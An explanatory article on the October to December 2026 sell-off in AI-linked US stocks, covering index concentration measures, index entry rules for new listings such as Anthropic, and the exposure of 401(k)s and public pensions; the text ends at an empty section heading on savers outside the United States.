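# Market concentration in AI stocks and fears of a wider financial crisis after the November 2026 sell-off

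## Stock indexes, AI companies and the November 2026 sell-off

Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a US stock index weighted towards technology companies, lost 18 percent of its value, and the broader S&P 500 lost 12 percent. AI stocks led both declines. These are shares of companies whose value depends heavily on AI spending or sales, such as chipmakers, large cloud companies and data-center firms. Stocks had recovered part of the loss by early December, but the fall had already prompted warnings of damage well beyond the stock market. According to these warnings, AI companies had become so large a part of Americans' investments that a crash in their shares would hurt retirement savings, household spending and eventually the lenders who had financed the boom.

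### Shares, indexes and bonds

A share is a small piece of ownership in a company. It gives its owner a claim on whatever the company earns after paying its workers, suppliers, taxes and lenders, an amount nobody guarantees. The share's price is what the last buyer paid, so it moves with opinions about profits that may be many years off. The price times the number of shares is the company's market value. *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100* (Sunny, 2026) gives the example of a company with a billion shares. If each share closes $10 lower, the market value falls by $10 billion, and the company's cash balance is a separate figure. When trillions "vanish" in a day, the owners could sell their shares for less than they could the day before, but no money has left any bank account.

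A stock index summarizes the prices of a list of shares in one number. In the three indexes that matter most here, a company's index weight, its portion of the total, is roughly proportional to its market value. If a company with a weight of 8 percent falls by 10 percent and nothing else moves, the index falls 0.8 percent. If a company with a weight of 0.1 percent went bankrupt and its shares became worthless, the index would fall only about 0.1 percent.

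The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies from every part of the economy, including banks, drugmakers and oil companies as well as technology firms. The Nasdaq Composite includes nearly every share that trades on the Nasdaq exchange, covering thousands of companies of all sizes. Technology companies have tended to list there, so it behaves like a technology index, although no rule makes it one. The Nasdaq 100 contains 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the same exchange. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, belongs to all three indexes. News reports often call either Nasdaq index "the Nasdaq", which makes the dollar figures below harder to interpret. They also quote the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 large companies with less technology in it.

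An index fund pools savers' money and buys the shares in an index in proportion to their weights. No manager decides whether Nvidia has become too expensive. If Nvidia's weight rises, a larger part of each saver's money in the fund is invested in Nvidia.

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower promises to pay interest and repay the loan on a set date, and defaults if it fails to do so. If a company goes bankrupt, its lenders collect before its shareholders get anything. A share can therefore lose half its price while the company keeps paying its lenders in full, and much of the dispute over the November warnings is about this difference between shareholders' and lenders' losses. A bond's yield is the yearly return that a buyer gets at the current price. Yields on US government bonds, known as Treasuries, affect other borrowers' costs because those borrowers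 generally have to pay more than the government does.

### From the October record to the trading halt in Seoul

On October 6 the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq Composite at a record 27,599.79, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 finished at 31,224.47, according to dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Nvidia's market value was close to $6 trillion. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at the bank UBS, was still strongly convinced that AI would grow, but wrote that the rally had narrowed to fewer shares. The Dow's performance supports her point, since it was still about 5 percent below its August peak when the S&P 500 and Nasdaq Composite set their records, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

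AI shares had several bad days in the second half of October. In the midterm elections on November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several governorships. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data center construction, as Gioino (2026) recounts in the Fortune article *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

Stocks initially rose after the midterm elections. On November 4 the Dow gained 3 percent, its best day after a midterm since 1982, and the S&P 500 gained 1.6 percent to 7,688.62. Oil prices had dropped more than 8 percent, and investors seemed to hope that divided government would bring steadier policy. Some of the biggest technology companies also rose, but some AI-related shares were already falling sharply. Vistra, a power company, lost 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes data-center equipment, lost 13 percent.

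The selling spread across the market on November 5. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia fell 9 percent, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) 17 percent, and an index of semiconductor companies 12 percent. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, fell less. Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2.2 percent and Microsoft lost 3.6 percent. The S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent, according to Sunny. The Nasdaq Composite was now nearly 12 percent below its October record, which put it in a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent peak.

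The most commonly cited figure for that Thursday's losses is $2.5 trillion, a Reuters estimate of the combined market value that Nasdaq 100 companies lost in one session. The Straits Times headline has only "Nasdaq", which readers could mistake for the Composite, but the article applies the figure to the Nasdaq 100. The estimate is plausible, since a $2.5 trillion loss in a 6.4 percent fall implies that the companies were worth about $39 trillion the evening before. Gioino's figure of roughly $3 trillion covers all US stocks, and Fortune published it at 3:41 p.m., before trading ended. That article had the S&P 500 down 3.8 percent in the early afternoon, and the index finished down 4.4 percent, so the full-day loss on all US stocks was probably more than $3 trillion. The two figures overlap almost entirely, so adding them would count the same losses twice.

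When Asian markets opened a few hours later, on November 6, South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8 percent within three minutes, and the exchange halted all trading in KOSPI shares for 20 minutes. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) put the losses right after the halt at 10 percent for the memory-chip maker Samsung Electronics and nearly 12 percent for its rival SK hynix. The previous morning, the exchange had taken a milder step, a "sidecar" that curbs computer-driven program trading, as Yonhap reported in *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The full halt was the exchange's tenth of the year, according to Yonhap's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), so it is weaker evidence of an unusual panic than it would be if halts were rare.

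### The second slide and the partial recovery

The low point was still two weeks away. Prices first recovered considerably, and on November 13 the S&P 500 closed at 7,561.67, only 3.3 percent below its record, according to figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). But the index had already begun a run of seven daily losses. By then Nvidia also faced a scandal that led to its co-founder Jensen Huang losing his post as chief executive.

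On Thursday, November 19, the second-to-last day of that run, the S&P 500 fell 2 percent and more than 90 percent of its member companies fell with it, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On Friday the index fell 3.7 percent, even though most stocks outside technology rose. The cereal maker General Mills gained 3.7 percent. The index fell more than on Thursday because Nvidia dropped 13.8 percent, Micron 13.9 percent, AMD 13.3 percent and Broadcom 12.1 percent. These figures come from another Associated Press report, NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The AI company Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the day before in the largest public offering ever, fell 9.1 percent.

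That Friday the S&P 500 closed at 6,910.39 and the Nasdaq Composite at 22,617.73, down 11.6 and 18.1 percent from October 6. These falls round to the 12 and 18 percent that the economist Laurence Kotlikoff gave on November 25 in *The Market's Tanking*. The S&P 500 had now entered a correction too, its first since March 2025.

On Monday, November 23, share prices jumped after Nvidia unexpectedly reinstated Huang. Two days later the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2 percent during the session but closed down 0.3 percent, which suggests how nervous trading had become (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*, 2026). The week was still the market's best in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026), but both indexes were heading for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*,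 2026).

The recovery continued into December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but stopped on December 4. Nvidia fell 7.8 percent that day after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Media reports also put annualized revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months and nearly 20 percent below the company's target for the quarter. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07 and the Nasdaq Composite at 24,186.78.

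In the table, the levels for November 5 are approximate and follow from that day's percentage falls.

| Close | S&P 500 | Below record | Nasdaq Composite | Below record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – |
| November 5 | about 7,350 | 6% | about 24,300 | 12% |
| November 13 | 7,561.67 | 3.3% | 25,136.27 | 8.9% |
| November 19 | 7,175.83 | 8.2% | 23,879.20 | 13.5% |
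| November 20 | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
| November 27 | 7,298.34 | 6.7% | 24,129.50 | 12.6% |
| December 1 | 7,404.20 | 5.3% | 24,800.05 | 10.1% |
| December 4 | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

A month after the crash of November 5, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were both slightly below their closing levels that day. The S&P 500 was still up about 6.6 percent for the year, and the Nasdaq Composite about 4 percent.

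### What investors blamed

On November 5, investors most often blamed the sell-off on fear of limits on data centers. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading pointed in The Straits Times to the governorships that Democrats had won, and analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk. In Texas, according to Sunny, the outgoing Republican governor had already ordered a pause in permits, and the Democrat who won the election had campaigned on halting new projects. Trading on November 4 supports this explanation, because data center suppliers sank while the market as a whole rose, but AI shares had been sliding since mid-October, so other causes must have contributed. Investors also blamed higher interest rates, which make it more expensive for "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius, smaller companies that rent out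 computing power for AI, to borrow for new buildings. However, the yield on ten-year Treasuries was about 5.3 percent on the day of the October record and only 4.93 percent at the market's bottom on November 20. The rise in rates in late summer may still have had a delayed effect by wearing down the weakest borrowers. A third, related worry was whether funding for all the planned construction would continue and whether AI would earn enough to justify it. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost half their market value or more within a month of the record. These explanations are traders' and analysts' interpretations of a falling market, and nobody measured how much each cause contributed.

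### The chain of claims in the warnings

The warnings that followed rest on a chain of claims. AI shares dominate the main indexes, so anyone with an index fund has a large stake in AI, whether or not they wanted one. A crash would shrink retirement savings, the danger Bloomberg stressed. People who lost savings would spend less, and businesses would lose sales. Meanwhile, AI companies that had borrowed heavily would struggle to raise new money, and some would default, causing losses for banks and investment funds. A $200 billion scenario in the Financial Times addresses this part of the chain. If those banks and funds then lent less to everyone else, a fall in technology shares would have become a financial crisis.

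Each claim needs its own evidence, because it could be false even if the one before it is true. The Friday when General Mills rose and the S&P 500 sank is good evidence for the first. Economists supported the spending claim before the worst of the slide. In Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026), published on November 17, Kathy Bostjancic of the insurer Nationwide said that rising share prices had made people feel less need to save, and that a slump could make them more cautious. Jeffrey Korzenik of Fifth Third Commercial Bank added that business investment could suffer too, even at companies with no connection to AI. Korzenik also thought that only a serious decline would affect spending much, and at that point the S&P 500 was down about 5 percent.

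The claim about lenders depends on borrowers defaulting, not just on prices falling. Investors were at least paying more to insure against default. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, and on November 5 the annual cost of five-year swaps on CoreWeave's debt reached a record 1,267.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or nearly 13 cents per dollar of debt insured.

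## What market concentration means and how it is measured

Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies make up most of an index's value. The November warnings start from the claim that anyone with an index fund has a large stake in AI. The size of that stake depends on which index the fund follows and which companies count as AI stocks.

### How a rising share gains weight

The economist Sohn points out in *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker* (2026) that in an index weighted by market value, ten companies worth $30 billion each would all have to double in value to offset a 10 percent fall at a company worth $3 trillion.

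A company's weight in an index fund rises when its shares outperform the index and falls when they lag it, even if the fund's manager doesn't trade. For example, a fund might hold $4 of one company's shares and $96 of everything else. If that company's share price doubles and the other prices stay the same, its weight rises from 4 percent to 7.7 percent ($8 out of $104). A company's new weight equals its old weight times (1 + its own return), divided by (1 + the index's return).

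Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 fell from about 7.1 percent to about 6.0 percent in the week to November 20, then rose to nearly 6.9 percent in the rebound week. The newsletter Der Stieg (2026) calculated in *Beneath the Index* that Nvidia's 22.9 percent fall took 123 points off the index, which had started the week at 7,561.67. Those figures imply the starting weight of about 7.1 percent. Nvidia gained 19.9 percent in the rebound week, according to Der Stieg.

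A fund that follows an equal-weighted index, by contrast, has to trade regularly. Once a quarter, the equal-weighted version of the S&P 500 puts about 20 cents of every $100 into each company, so the fund has to sell some of whatever has risen most and buy whatever has lagged. The columnist Thackray (2026) estimated in *Equal weight S&P 500 ETFs playing defence* that equal weighting cuts the technology sector from 34 percent of the index to about 15 percent.

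### The ten largest companies

The most common measure of concentration is the combined weight of the ten largest companies in an index. In the S&P 500, it stayed at around 18 to 23 percent from 1990 to 2015, then rose to a record 40.7 percent at the end of 2025, according to RBC Wealth Management's *The ‘Great Narrowing’*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, put it at 41 percent in May 2026. Chase's *Economic outlook* put it at about 38 percent at the end of June, some 10 percentage points above the share held by the leaders of the dot-com era.

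These figures are not fully consistent. The difference between 41 and 38 percent may come partly from Alphabet, which has two classes of shares in the index and can be counted as one company or two. Chase's comparison also implies about 28 percent for the dot-com era, which is above the range RBC Wealth Management gives. RBC used year-end values, which can miss a mid-year peak. But by any of these counts, the ten largest companies make up much more of the index than they did in 2000.

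The ten largest companies made up 37.7 percent of total US market value on October 31, 2025, according to data from the Center for Research in Security Prices reported in Bullbrief's *US Stock Market Concentration Breaks 1930s Record* (2026). The previous month-end peak was in May 1932. The 20 largest companies made up 50.8 percent of the S&P 500 on October 31, 2025, up from 45.9 percent a year earlier, according to an industry report summarized in Benzinga's *These 20 Stocks Now Make Up Half Of The S&P 500* (2025).

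### Which companies count as AI stocks

The top-ten weight includes companies that have little to do with AI. In May 2026 the top ten included the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway and the drugmaker Eli Lilly, according to Webull, a trading platform. Measuring AI exposure requires a different list of companies, and no official one exists.

Many commentators use the technology sector's share of the S&P 500 instead. It reached 39 percent in June 2026, compared with a dot-com high of about 33 percent, according to Benzinga's *Tech's Grip On S&P 500 Hits Record 39%* (2026). In late November, Der Stieg put it at 36.7 percent and Thackray at 34 percent. But the sector is a poor substitute for a list of AI stocks. It includes Apple, which earns most of its money from phones and has the largest weight in the index, at about 8 percent. It leaves out Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which the standard classification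 puts among consumer and communication companies. It also leaves out Vistra, the power company whose shares sank over fears about data centers.

The economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used a narrow list of seven companies at the center of the data-center buildout. Their value had more than tripled since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, while the rest of the US market had risen by about half, and they accounted for about two-fifths of the total increase. These figures suggest that the seven grew from about a seventh of the value of all US public companies to about a quarter. If they were worth 1 unit at the start and all other companies 6, the seven gained 2 units and the others 3, which gives the seven two-fifths of the increase and 3 of the resulting 12 units.

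Broader lists of AI stocks give much higher numbers. The Kobeissi Letter, a market commentary, calculated that AI stocks fell more than 13 percent in October while the rest of the S&P 500 gained 8 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge* (2026). The whole index lost about 1 percent that month. If these figures are right, AI stocks made up about 42 percent of the index. Webull quoted a commentator who said in May that nearly 50 cents of every dollar was going into AI-linked stocks.

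A saver with $100 in an S&P 500 fund therefore has between $25 and $50 in AI stocks, depending on which companies are on the list. Even $25 is a lot for someone who never chose to invest in AI, so the first claim in the warnings holds up. However, a commentator who wants to alarm readers can raise the figure by adding companies to the list.

### The effective number of stocks

A third measure uses every weight in the index. The effective number of stocks is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights:

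N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The formula gives the number of equally large companies that would make an index just as concentrated. The result is 500 for an index of 500 companies that each have a weight of 0.2 percent, and close to 1 if one company has nearly all the value.

In an index where ten companies each make up 4 percent and another 490 share the remaining 60 percent equally, the squared weights of the ten add up to 0.016 and those of the 490 to about 0.0007. The total is about 0.0167, and one divided by that is about 60, so the index is as concentrated as one with 60 companies of equal size.

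The real S&P 500 is probably a little more concentrated than that. Thackray gives weights of about 8 percent for Apple and 6 percent each for Microsoft and Nvidia. These weights and a top-ten weight of 38 percent imply an effective number of just over 50 at most. The actual number would be lower because the remaining companies differ in size.

Now suppose that the ten giants in the example lose 40 percent of their value and the other companies lose 10 percent.

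| | Value before | Fall | Value after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 40 | 40% | 24 | 31% |
| Other 490 companies | 60 | 10% | 54 | 69% |
| Whole index | 100 | 22% | 78 | 100% |

The index falls 22 percent, and the ten giants account for 16 of the 22 points. An equal-weighted index of the same 500 companies would fall only 10.6 percent. The crash also makes the index less concentrated, raising the effective number from about 60 to about 96.

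The effective number does not account for whether companies rise and fall together. If the ten giants always moved by the same percentage, they would behave like a single company with a weight of 40 percent, and counting them as one would lower the effective number from 60 to about 6.

### The Nasdaq 100 and indexes outside the United States

The Nasdaq 100 is narrower than the S&P 500, so each technology giant has a larger weight in it. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 were worth about $39 trillion on the evening before the November 5 crash, and had already lost about $4 trillion since early October, according to The Kobeissi Letter. At the October record, Nvidia was worth close to $6 trillion and made up roughly 14 percent of the Nasdaq 100, about twice its weight in the S&P 500 in mid-November.

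A world index reduces exposure to US technology companies less than its name suggests, because US companies make up well over half of the standard world indexes. If the US share is two-thirds, a company that makes up 6 percent of the S&P 500 makes up about 4 percent of the world index. Some world indexes also include the large Asian chipmakers.

Those chipmakers dominate their home markets. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are by far the largest companies in South Korea's KOSPI, which helps explain why trading halted across the whole market when their shares fell on November 6. The chip manufacturer TSMC alone has made up more than a third of Taiwan's main index in recent years. A Taiwanese saver with a local index fund can therefore depend more heavily on AI spending than an American with an S&P 500 fund.

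### How index rules treat newly listed AI companies

S&P 500 funds did not own Anthropic when its shares fell on their second day of trading. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), which runs the index, considers adding a company only after it has traded for at least 12 months following its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. The company must also have made a profit over the past year.

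In June 2026 the index committee decided against shortening the 12-month wait to six months and refused to make exceptions based on size alone, according to Veiga (2026), in *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*. Anthropic therefore cannot join before November 2027. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, may have to wait longer than 12 months because analysts at Evercore ISI did not expect it to make an annual profit until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026).

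The exchange operator Nasdaq (2026), by contrast, has made it faster for very large new companies to enter the Nasdaq 100. Since May 1, 2026, they can normally join after 15 trading days, while the wait used to be at least three months, according to Quartz (2026). SpaceX joined under the new rule in July with a weight of about 1.3 percent, by J.P. Morgan's estimate. Anthropic, which began trading on November 19, will join on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Its market value on December 3 was $1.58 trillion, just below Meta's. Other index providers, including FTSE Russell, have also been changing their entry rules, according to The Financial Express' *New Nasdaq rules to include fast entry for new listings* (2026).

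Nasdaq also changed how it weights companies with a small free float, which is the portion of a company's shares that outsiders can trade. Under the old rules, a company with a free float below 10 percent could not enter the index, and a company above that line counted at its full market value. Now a company counts at three times the value of its free float, up to its full market value. For example, a company worth $1 trillion with a free float of 12 percent used to count at $1 trillion and now counts at $360 billion. With a free float of 5 percent, it used to be excluded and now counts at $150 billion. Nasdaq described the new method as more conservative, which is true in the first case, but in the second it forces index funds to buy shares that they previously could not hold through this index.

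During Nasdaq's consultation, professional fund managers mostly supported fast entry, arguing that an index without some of the largest companies misrepresents the market. Several individual investors objected in nearly identical letters. They worried that 15 days gives traders too little time to settle on a sensible price, and that the rule could steer savers' money into overvalued shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares index funds to force-fed geese and cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds following the Nasdaq 100 will need more than $12 billion of Anthropic shares.

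Anthropic's first weeks of trading partly support the objectors. The shares closed below their $83 offering price on November 25, then rose nearly 50 percent from their low in six sessions, to $121.04. Funds will have to pay whatever the price is in late December. But $12 billion is less than 1 percent of the company's market value, and waiting longer would not guarantee savers a better price.

### High prices, monopolies and shared dependence on AI spending

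Concentration and valuation are separate measures, though people often treat high concentration as a sign that shares are too expensive. If every share price in an index doubled overnight, the market would be twice as expensive relative to profits, but each company's weight would stay the same. An index can also be highly concentrated and cheap if its largest companies fell less than the rest in a slump.

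Stock market concentration is different from monopoly. Competition authorities also add up squared shares, in a measure called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, but they use each company's share of sales in one product market. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all have large weights in the S&P 500, yet they compete with each other to rent out computing power. A town's only water company has a monopoly but may not appear in any major index. Nvidia has both a dominant position in AI chips and a large index weight, which may be why the two ideas are easy to confuse.

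For the November warnings, the most important mistake to avoid is confusing large weights with shares that move together. Many AI companies depend on the same capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. In Sohn's example, when Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, Nvidia gets revenue right away, while Microsoft has to find customers over several years to earn the money back. If Microsoft decides those customers are not coming, Nvidia loses sales, and so do its suppliers and the companies that equip the data centers.

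A large part of the index's profit growth now comes from this spending. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI-related investment would account for roughly 40 percent of the S&P 500's earnings growth in 2026, according to Paasa's *The Hollow Rally*. Evercore's strategists found that Micron, Nvidia and Alphabet alone accounted for more than 40 percent of the upward revisions to 2026 profit forecasts, as Parameter reported. Both figures are investment firms' estimates, cited here second-hand, but both indicate that the growth has a narrow base.

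Shares of chip buyers and chip sellers do not always fall together. A cut in chip spending reduces Nvidia's revenue but leaves Amazon with more cash, at least for a while. On November 5 Nvidia and AMD fell several times as far as Amazon and Alphabet. Over that week the S&P 500 fell 2.7 percent, but Der Stieg found gains of 2.8 percent for the sector that normally includes Amazon and 2.3 percent for the one that includes Alphabet and Meta. The hyperscalers' large weights probably cushioned the index that week. They did not do so two weeks later, when Microsoft lost 7.5 percent and the communication sector lost 9.4 percent.

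### Is concentration dangerous in itself?

The example index's concentration adds little risk if companies' own swings are independent of one another. Suppose that forces common to all shares give the market's yearly return a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and that each company's own swings have a standard deviation of 30 points. The companies' independent swings partly cancel out, leaving 30 divided by the square root of the effective number. That is 1.3 points for an equal-weighted index of 500 companies and 3.9 points for the example index, which has an effective number of 60. Adding the common swings, by taking the square root of the sum of the squares, gives a total of 15.1 points for the first index and 15.5 for the second, a difference few savers would notice.

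The result changes if the ten largest companies rise and fall together because they depend on the same spending. Then 40 percent of the index moves by 30 points at once, which adds 12 points of variation and brings the total to about 19. These inputs are illustrative, and real AI companies fall somewhere between moving independently and moving in lockstep. But the calculation suggests that a top-ten weight of 40 percent would worry investors much less if the ten were, say, a drugmaker, a bank, an oil company and seven others with unrelated businesses.

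There is little historical evidence that high concentration predicts a crash. S&P Global's *In the Shadows of Giants* examined six decades of data and called the relationship between concentration and market performance "quite subtle". One reason is that concentration can fall whether the market rises or falls. In the worked example, the ten giants' weight dropped from 40 to 31 percent as the index lost 22 percent. Their weight would also drop to 31 percent if their value stayed the same and the other 490 companies gained 50 percent, but the index would then rise 30 percent.

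The market also moved in opposite directions after the two best-known earlier peaks in concentration. The dot-com peak came just before a long slump, but the peak of May 1932 came within weeks of the bottom of the Great Depression crash, so an investor who sold in response would have done so at close to the worst possible time. More recently, anyone who left the market when the top-ten weight first rose above its old range of 18 to 23 percent missed years of large gains.

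Comparisons of equal-weighted and value-weighted returns depend heavily on the dates. RBC Wealth Management found that the equal-weighted S&P 500 beat the ordinary index by roughly 1.5 percentage points a year from 2003 through 2022. Thackray, who starts from the 2008 financial crisis, considers the ordinary index the better choice so far because large companies have outperformed small ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of concentration, because an equal-weighted fund also puts more money into smaller companies and regularly buys shares that have lagged.

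The largest companies have large index weights mostly because they earn large profits, as their defenders argue. Lichtenberg reports that the ten largest companies had 41 percent of the S&P 500's market value in May and 34 percent of its profits, double their share of profits in 1996. The index would therefore still be highly concentrated if weights matched profits. The gap between the two shares means that investors paid about 35 percent more per dollar of profit for the top ten than for the other companies, which could be reasonable if the top ten's profits grow faster.

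Large profits are good evidence that the giants' weights are not arbitrary, but they do not show that the weights will last, especially when the profits come from AI spending itself. Nvidia records its profit when it sells a chip, while Microsoft spreads the cost of that chip over the years it expects to use it. During a construction boom, the two companies' combined profits therefore rise before anyone knows whether customers will pay enough for the computing power. If spending fell, Nvidia's profits would fall quickly and Microsoft would still have years of costs to record.

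### Equal-weighted and value-weighted indexes in the sell-off

Concentration accounted for the S&P 500's entire loss in October. A few heavily weighted AI stocks pulled the index down even though the average large US company was doing well. According to Sohn, the index fell about 1 percent while its equal-weighted version gained about 5 percent, the widest monthly gap in favor of the equal-weighted version since April 2009, and the gap grew even wider in the first half of November.

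In the week to November 20, by contrast, the fall hit most of the market. The S&P 500 lost 8.6 percent, and Der Stieg put the loss on its equal-weighted series at 6.6 percent. All 11 sectors fell. Technology accounted for slightly more than half of the S&P 500's loss, well above its weight of 36.7 percent, but the index without technology would still have lost 6.6 percent. On these figures, the giants' large weights added only about 2 percentage points to the index's loss. Interest rates are one likely reason the fall was so broad. Minutes that the US central bank published that Wednesday showed officials expecting to tighten further, which also hurts companies with no connection to AI.

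The equal-weighted figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a small newsletter and fits poorly with the daily reports. Most shares outside technology rose on Friday, November 20, so for the equal-weighted index to end the week down 6.6 percent, the average company must have lost about that much by Thursday, when the S&P 500 was down only 5.1 percent. That is possible because Thursday's fall was broad, but the true gap between the two indexes that week may have been wider than 2 points.

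## How a fall in AI shares reaches retirement savings

In the week of the November 5 crash, Bloomberg published an analysis of thousands of company filings, regulatory documents and credit deals. Bloomberg concluded that markets around the world had never depended so heavily on technology, and that most of this dependence was a bet on AI. The Bloomberg figures below come from a November 6 summary of the analysis, *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

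Technology companies made up nearly half of the S&P 500. The index gained almost $32 trillion in value between the launch of ChatGPT and November 3, and ten companies, all tied to AI, accounted for more than half of that gain. Bloomberg examined more than 70 pension funds and found that they held about 44 percent of their share investments, or $610 billion, in technology. Even the big cloud companies could no longer pay for their data centers with their own cash, so they were raising more and more money in the stock and bond markets, where savers' money is invested. John Pease of the investment firm GMO warned that too many people had put too much money into these shares.

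The 44 percent covers technology, a broader category than AI. Bloomberg's "nearly half" of the S&P 500 is also well above the 36.7 percent that Der Stieg gave for the official technology sector, probably because Bloomberg counted companies such as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla. If $610 billion is 44 percent of the funds' shareholdings, those shareholdings total about $1.4 trillion, only part of what US pension funds own. Phoenix nevertheless infers from these funds' holdings that nearly every American with a retirement account owns a piece of AI. That is probably true, but the evidence for it comes from a different kind of account.

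### From a paycheck to Nvidia shares

Many American workers save for retirement in a 401(k), an account that the employer sets up and the worker owns. Part of each paycheck goes into funds from a short menu, and the employer often contributes too. An individual retirement account (IRA) works similarly, but the saver opens it without an employer. In both, the saver bears any loss. The Investment Company Institute, the US fund industry's trade group, put all US retirement assets at about $48 trillion in September 2025, including roughly $10 trillion in 401(k)s. In recent years, about 70 percent of 401(k) money has been in shares.

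Many employers enroll new workers automatically and put their money in a target-date fund unless the workers choose something else. The fund, which is named for a retirement year, starts with around 90 percent in shares and gradually moves into bonds, so that a saver close to retirement has roughly half in each. About two-thirds of 401(k) savers at Fidelity, a large manager of such accounts, keep everything in one of these funds, according to *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

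Suppose a 30-year-old puts $500 into a target-date fund, which spends $450 of it on shares. If those shares match the S&P 500 and AI companies make up 40 percent of the index, $180 goes to AI companies, including about $30 to Nvidia. The fund invests the next payday's contribution the same way, whatever the saver thinks of AI.

ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, gives the example of a municipal employee in Texas whose employer automatically enrolled her in a retirement plan in 2018. She never changed her investments, and a substantial part of her retirement now depends on Nvidia's data-center revenue. Many savers do not know how much of their 401(k) is in large technology companies, according to the Shelbyville Times-Gazette's *How to protect your retirement savings if the AI boom fizzles*.

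ProMarket also concludes that any policy that lowers the value of AI companies, such as breaking up Alphabet, now reduces workers' own retirement savings, including those of the workers it is meant to protect. The week of the midterm elections fits this argument well. Voters passed limits on data centers on Tuesday, and many of them had less in their retirement accounts by Thursday evening.

Target-date funds dilute the exposure somewhat. They often keep a third or more of their share holdings outside the United States, so their savers usually have less in American AI companies than savers in a plain S&P 500 fund. However, some of the money invested abroad goes to Asian chipmakers. Three of them account for more than a quarter of the standard emerging-markets index, according to a Bloomberg report that the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn relayed in September.

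### Traditional pensions

A traditional pension promises a retired worker a set monthly payment for life, and the employer must cover that payment even if the pension fund's investments do badly. When AI shares fall, a retired teacher's check normally stays the same, but the school district or state has to pay more into the fund. Taxpayers eventually bear the loss, or future teachers do if the state makes their pensions less generous.

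State and local pension funds hold at least $578 billion in AI-related stocks, and Nvidia is the largest of these holdings, according to *Public pensions have $578 billion riding on AI stocks* (John, 2026). The figure comes from a nonprofit that published its count just before the crash of November 5, according to *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI Stocks* (Ehsan, 2026). A 40 percent fall in those shares would cost the funds about $230 billion, or roughly $1,700 for every household in the country. Households would not have to pay that sum all at once, because pension funds usually spread a bad year's loss over several years of higher contributions, and a recovery in the meantime would cancel part of it.

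The nonprofit's count is a minimum. In Royal (2026), *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*, Anthony Randazzo of the pension research group Equable said in August that some public pension funds do not regularly publish good information about which shares they own. Even a fund that studies its own holdings closely may produce a wide range of estimates. The retirement system for Los Angeles County employees estimated that 8 to 19 percent of its portfolio was AI-related, according to Wallstreetcn. These percentages are lower than AI's weight in the S&P 500 partly because pension funds also own bonds, real estate and other assets.

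Pension funds have not, on the whole, bet on AI more heavily than other investors. Markov Processes International, an analytics firm, examined about 50 large funds and found that their average exposure was close to the normal level. CalPERS, a California fund and the largest public pension fund in the United States, was an exception. Its exposure above that level had been rising, mainly through large companies that had not yet gone public.

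### Savers outside the United States

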